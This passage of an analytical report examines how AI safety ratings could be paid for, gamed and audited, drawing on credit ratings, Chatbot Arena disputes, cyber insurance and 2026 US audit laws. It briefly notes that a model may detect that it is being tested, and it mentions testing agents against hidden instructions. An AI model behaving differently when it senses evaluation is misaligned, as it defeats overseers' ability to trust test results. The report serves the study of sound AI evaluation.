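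The agencies also had financial reasons not to examine the securities too closely. Until the early 1970s investors paid for credit ratings, but by the 2000s the banks that issued the securities were paying. Moody's revenue from rating such securities rose from $199 million in 2000 to $887 million in 2006, when it made up 44% of the company's total revenue. A bank that disliked one agency's rating could hire another agency. Banks could also run the agencies' models and adjust a pool until it just qualified for the rating they wanted.

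Choosing among raters biases the published grades even if every rater is honest. Suppose three agencies estimate the default rate of a pool of loans whose true rate is 5%. Their errors are independent and typically one percentage point. If the bank selling the pool always hires the agency with the lowest estimate, the published figure will average about 4.2%.

Payment by the issuer can't be the whole explanation, because companies also paid for the ratings of their ordinary bonds, and those ratings held up much better. Anyone could compare corporate bond ratings with decades of recorded defaults. Without such a record, an agency could much more easily persuade itself to accept a generous assumption.

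### When raters disagree

Consulting several raters may give buyers little protection when the raters measure something vague. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies that rate companies' environmental, social and governance performance. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, with an average of 0.54. Credit ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, by contrast, had a correlation of 0.99.

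If scores are normally distributed, two raters whose scores have a correlation of 0.54 rank a random pair of companies in the same order about 68% of the time. Chance alone would give 50%, and a correlation of 0.99 would give about 95%.

Berg and his co-authors sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into common categories and split the disagreement into three sources. The examples apply the same split to the shop's refund agent:

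| Source | Share of the disagreement | What it would mean for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 56% | Both raters score data leaks, but one tests for them and the other reads the shop's privacy policy |
| Scope | 38% | One rater includes copyright claims and the other doesn't |
| Weights | 6% | One rater gives leaks 30 points and the other gives them 20 |

If AI ratings behave similarly, agreeing on how to test each item would do much more to make raters consistent than agreeing on the points in a rating schedule. In the same study, agencies that thought well of a company overall also tended to score it higher in individual categories. An agency rating AI systems could reduce this effect by having different people score each part without seeing the other results.

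Agreement isn't proof of accuracy, though. Moody's and Standard & Poor's both gave top grades to mortgage securities that later failed.

### How developers can raise a score without improving safety

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for AI models, has already had a dispute about gaming. Its users ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. The votes determine each model's score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large companies could test many private variants and publish only the results they liked. Meta tested 27 variants in the months before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

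In the researchers' simulation, picking the best of ten variants raised the published score by about 100 points. A lead of that size implies that a model would beat its rival 64% of the time, compared with 50% if their scores were equal. LMArena, which ran the leaderboard, replied that the simulation was misleading. It calculated that the best of 50 equally good variants would gain only about 11 points after 3,000 votes each, and that new votes after release would remove that gain.

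LMArena is probably right that luck has only a small effect. With 3,000 votes, chance typically moves a score by about six points, so the best of 27 identical models would score only about 13 points too high. But variants aren't identical, and a developer can pick the one that best suits the leaderboard's voters. Meta's high-ranking entry was an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation, not the version it released for download. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer. New votes for the experimental version wouldn't have measured how good the released one was.

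Luck matters more in safety tests that look for rare failures. An agent that fails on average once in 200 conversations has a 13% chance of getting through 400 test conversations without a failure. If the developer privately tests ten equally bad variants and publishes only the best result, the chance of publishing a result with no failures rises to 76%. The rater can prevent this by recording every attempt and grading the chosen version only on 400 new conversations, which brings the chance back to 13%.

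Developers can also train for the test. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from Chatbot Arena, while 83 models with openly available weights had received less than a third combined. The researchers also trained a small model with and without Chatbot Arena data. When that data made up 70% of the training mixture, the model's win rate on a set of similar questions was 49.9%, compared with 23.5% when there was none. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, did not improve. LMArena objected that an AI model had judged the 500 answers, so the experiment didn't measure the effect on human votes. It still shows that a developer with access to questions like those in a test can raise a model's score without making the model better at other things.

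A rating based on secret questions is harder to train for, but the developer may learn the questions by logging the test. Changing some of the questions each time helps, as does having testers use the product as ordinary customers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety similarly buys most of the cars it crashes from dealers, so a manufacturer can't prepare a special one. Hiding the test from the developer doesn't help if the model can detect that it is being tested.

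The third way to get a better grade is to limit what the rater can see. Trout and colleagues point out that the depth of a test depends on how much access the applicant gives the testers, and suggest that insurers charge less for deeper access. Someone who can only chat with the shop's agent can test little beyond how it handles manipulative conversations and hidden instructions, which are worth 20 of the 100 points in the rating schedule. They can't check the refund limit, the logs or the human reviewers. If the rater accepts the shop's claims about these, the shop can easily earn points by refusing access.

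A developer that can veto publication can hide a bad grade completely. The contract should therefore let the rater publish the result, or at least disclose that the developer withdrew.

### Who pays

Someone has to pay for all this testing, and each possible payer creates a different problem:

| Who pays | Example | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| The rated company | Credit ratings since the 1970s | The rater risks losing the client if it gives a bad grade |
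| Buyers | Credit ratings before the 1970s | Others can learn the grade without paying |
| Insurers | Fire classes, crash tests, FM's inspections | The insurer cares mainly about losses that it covers, and doesn't want to annoy customers |
| The state | British food hygiene ratings | Budgets and political pressure can affect how much it tests |

Buyers have the most reason to want accurate grades, but a grade is useful to most of them only once it is widely known, and by then few have a reason to pay for it. A large bank might pay for a private report on an AI supplier, but a small shop probably wouldn't.

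Insurers can lose money if a grade is too generous, but they can exclude a harm from coverage instead of measuring it. If they follow Trout and colleagues' advice to exclude failures at model providers, they will have less reason to pay for tests of shared defects.

An insurer owned by the companies it rates has a further conflict of interest. Some large companies insure themselves through a subsidiary, called a captive, which is very unlikely to give its parent a bad rating. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, prefers a mutual owned by several AI developers, because no single member would control its board. Members would have a reason to check one another because they would pay for one another's accidents. But they might also all want to keep standards low if strict ones would slow them all down.

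Rated companies can pay without choosing their rater. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that tested this with factories in Gujarat, India. Normally each factory hired its own pollution auditor. In the experiment, some factories instead got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone else might repeat the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limits, and the factories responded by polluting less.

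The experiment changed how auditors were chosen, where their pay came from and how their work was checked all at once, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed. Pollution is also easier to measure twice than the safety of an AI agent. The experiment is still better evidence than exists for any payment model in AI, and a rater could copy the arrangement cheaply. Developers would pay a standard fee into a fund, the fund would assign the testers, and a second team would retest a random sample of products.

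### Whether insurers will reward safety

Supporters of insurance hope that it will make AI safer as well as pay for accidents. Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that AI suppliers need insurance to win business customers and will adopt whatever safeguards insurers require. All three work for or with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells such insurance.

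Based on the history of cyber insurance, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, expect insurers to rely on blunt measures such as a customer's size and industry. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security convened experts to find ways to expand the cyber insurance market, in the hope that insurers would identify the best security measures and reward firms for adopting them. Schwarcz and Wolff say insurers largely didn't do this.

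Cyber insurers lacked data at first, because most victims didn't have to report attacks and attackers kept changing their methods. Assessing a large company's computers properly was also expensive, so insurers relied on questionnaires even though the answers were unreliable. Because insurers couldn't tell careful firms from careless ones, most set premiums by revenue and industry, so a firm that spent more on security got no discount.

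*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) explains that competition also discourages thorough assessments, because brokers and clients press insurers to keep them light and an insurer that refuses may lose the customer. Insurers often don't learn from their own claims either. The lawyers they send after an attack may not want anyone to record which safeguards were missing, because the victim's opponents could use the record in court.

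CSIS describes a similar problem in AI insurance, where insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether those customers have the safeguards they claim. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify such claims.

Trout accepts much of this history but thinks it is out of date. Cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously, with help from cloud companies, and have agreed on some basic requirements. He also argues that even blunt prices are useful, because premiums still rise with use, which discourages companies from deploying too much too quickly. That could slow a reckless developer, but two shops with equally busy agents would pay the same whether or not they had a refund limit, so the price would give neither a reason to add one.

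### What cyber insurers' loss ratios show

Trout and colleagues cite the loss ratios of the 20 largest American cyber insurance groups as evidence that better underwriting and advice reduce losses. The gap between the quarter of groups with the highest loss ratios and the quarter with the lowest was 53 percentage points in 2019 and 74 points in 2020, during a surge in ransomware. They argue that accurate pricing alone can't explain such large differences, and that careful client selection, compulsory security measures and advice must also have had an effect.

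Some of the gap in loss ratios is due to luck. Suppose 20 insurers have identical clients, and each expects 100 claims a year and a loss ratio of 50%. If the standard deviation of claim costs is twice the average, the loss ratios of the five luckiest insurers will typically be about 25 percentage points lower than those of the five unluckiest. That is roughly half of the gap in 2019. The difference would be even larger if insurers had fewer claims or if claim costs varied more.

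The wider gap in 2020 doesn't rule out luck or any other explanation. If ransomware raised every insurer's losses by 40%, a 53-point gap would grow to 74 points even if the relative quality of their underwriting stayed the same.

Loss ratios also depend on prices, so a lower ratio doesn't necessarily mean a safer client. An insurer that charges $150 to cover expected losses of $60 has a loss ratio of 40%, while a competitor that charges $100 for the same client has a ratio of 60%.

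An insurer that selects safer firms will tend to have fewer attacks among its customers, but selection doesn't make any firm safer. Suppose 500 firms each have a 1% chance of an attack each year and another 500 each have a 3% chance. If one insurer takes all the safer firms and another takes the rest, they can expect five and 15 attacks a year. If they split both groups evenly, each can expect ten, so the total is still 20.

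Sorting insurers by loss ratio can't separate these explanations, and neither can the low loss ratios that Trout and colleagues cite for specialist insurers such as Beazley. Researchers could rank insurers by their results in 2018 to 2020, then compare their later results to see how much of the gap persists. A persistent gap would rule out pure luck. To find out whether an insurer makes its clients safer, researchers would have to follow the same clients over time. For example, if an insurer started to require a new safeguard at renewal, clients who renewed in January would adopt it months before those who renewed in December. Fewer attacks on the January group during those months would be good evidence that the requirement worked.

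Until somebody does this, Schwarcz and Wolff have the stronger argument about whether insurers make firms safer. Their case against ratings themselves is weaker. Marsh McLennan's studies found that some outside measures of security predict attacks, so an insurer can sort clients better than by size and industry if it is willing to pay for the information and use it in its prices. A safety rating strictly only has to sort clients. Whether a good grade also earns a discount large enough to change a company's behaviour is a separate question.

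The two sides agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. Schwarcz and Wolff want rules that make companies report AI harms and carry out audits and tests early. Trout also wants transparency rules, because without them an insurer may find it cheaper to pay for lawyers than for safety.

### American rules for AI auditors

Several American rules adopted in 2026 will create work for outside auditors, with very different conditions on independence:

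| Rule | Who it covers | Independence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result | Audits begin in 2028 |
| California SB 813 | AI systems and models, voluntarily | Assessors must stay independent of the companies they assess | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
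| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | A state registry with standards for independence | Signed in September 2026 |
| White House accord | Six technology companies | Calls for an external auditor | Voluntary |

Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The governor signed the law in July. An auditor must assess the developer's internal controls and check whether the developer complies with the law, including whether it follows its own published plan for managing catastrophic risks.

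The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to all materials it reasonably needs. But the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and may ban it from copying documents or taking notes. The auditor's report must list the people involved and any conflicts of interest they have. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

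The developer still chooses and pays its auditor, much as banks chose their credit rating agencies. The ban on fees that depend on the result wouldn't have prevented generous credit ratings, because a generous rater's main reward is being hired again. The law's audit section doesn't limit how long an auditor can serve or stop a developer from replacing one after a bad report. It also doesn't specify whether an auditor that earns consulting fees from the developer has a "financial interest" in it.

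Redactions make it harder for outsiders to check the auditor's work. The state can request the report, but DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version. The developer must keep that version for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterward. A first violation of the law can cost up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

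Latham & Watkins also expects qualified auditors to be scarce at first, because financial auditors often lack AI safety expertise and AI safety researchers often lack auditing experience. With few firms to choose from, developers would find it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, but each auditor would depend heavily on a few clients.

CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. This concern seems fair given the mortgage ratings, because vague standards leave an auditor room to please its client. The law lets developers follow equivalent federal rules instead, if Illinois recognises any, but those rules would also have to require independent audits.

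California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of "independent verification organizations", which must have suitable expertise and use credible methods, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The state's Government Operations Agency will run the system and convene working groups on standards. An earlier California Assembly analysis described a more ambitious version, in which a new state commission would have written minimum standards and also advanced ones for companies that do much better than the law requires. Two levels would have been closer to a rating than a single pass mark is. The bill's source was the non-profit Fathom, according to California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). Fathom also sponsored the CSIS research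 on AI insurance.

CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. The California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's *AB 1405* (2025) describes a version of the bill whose audit standards covered only audits carried out under a state law. They would not have covered a private grade that no law requires, such as one for the shop's refund agent.

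On September 29 President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House accord. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Nobody can enforce it in court, so a company that dismissed its auditor over a bad report would risk only embarrassment. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord, and on October 4 he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force".
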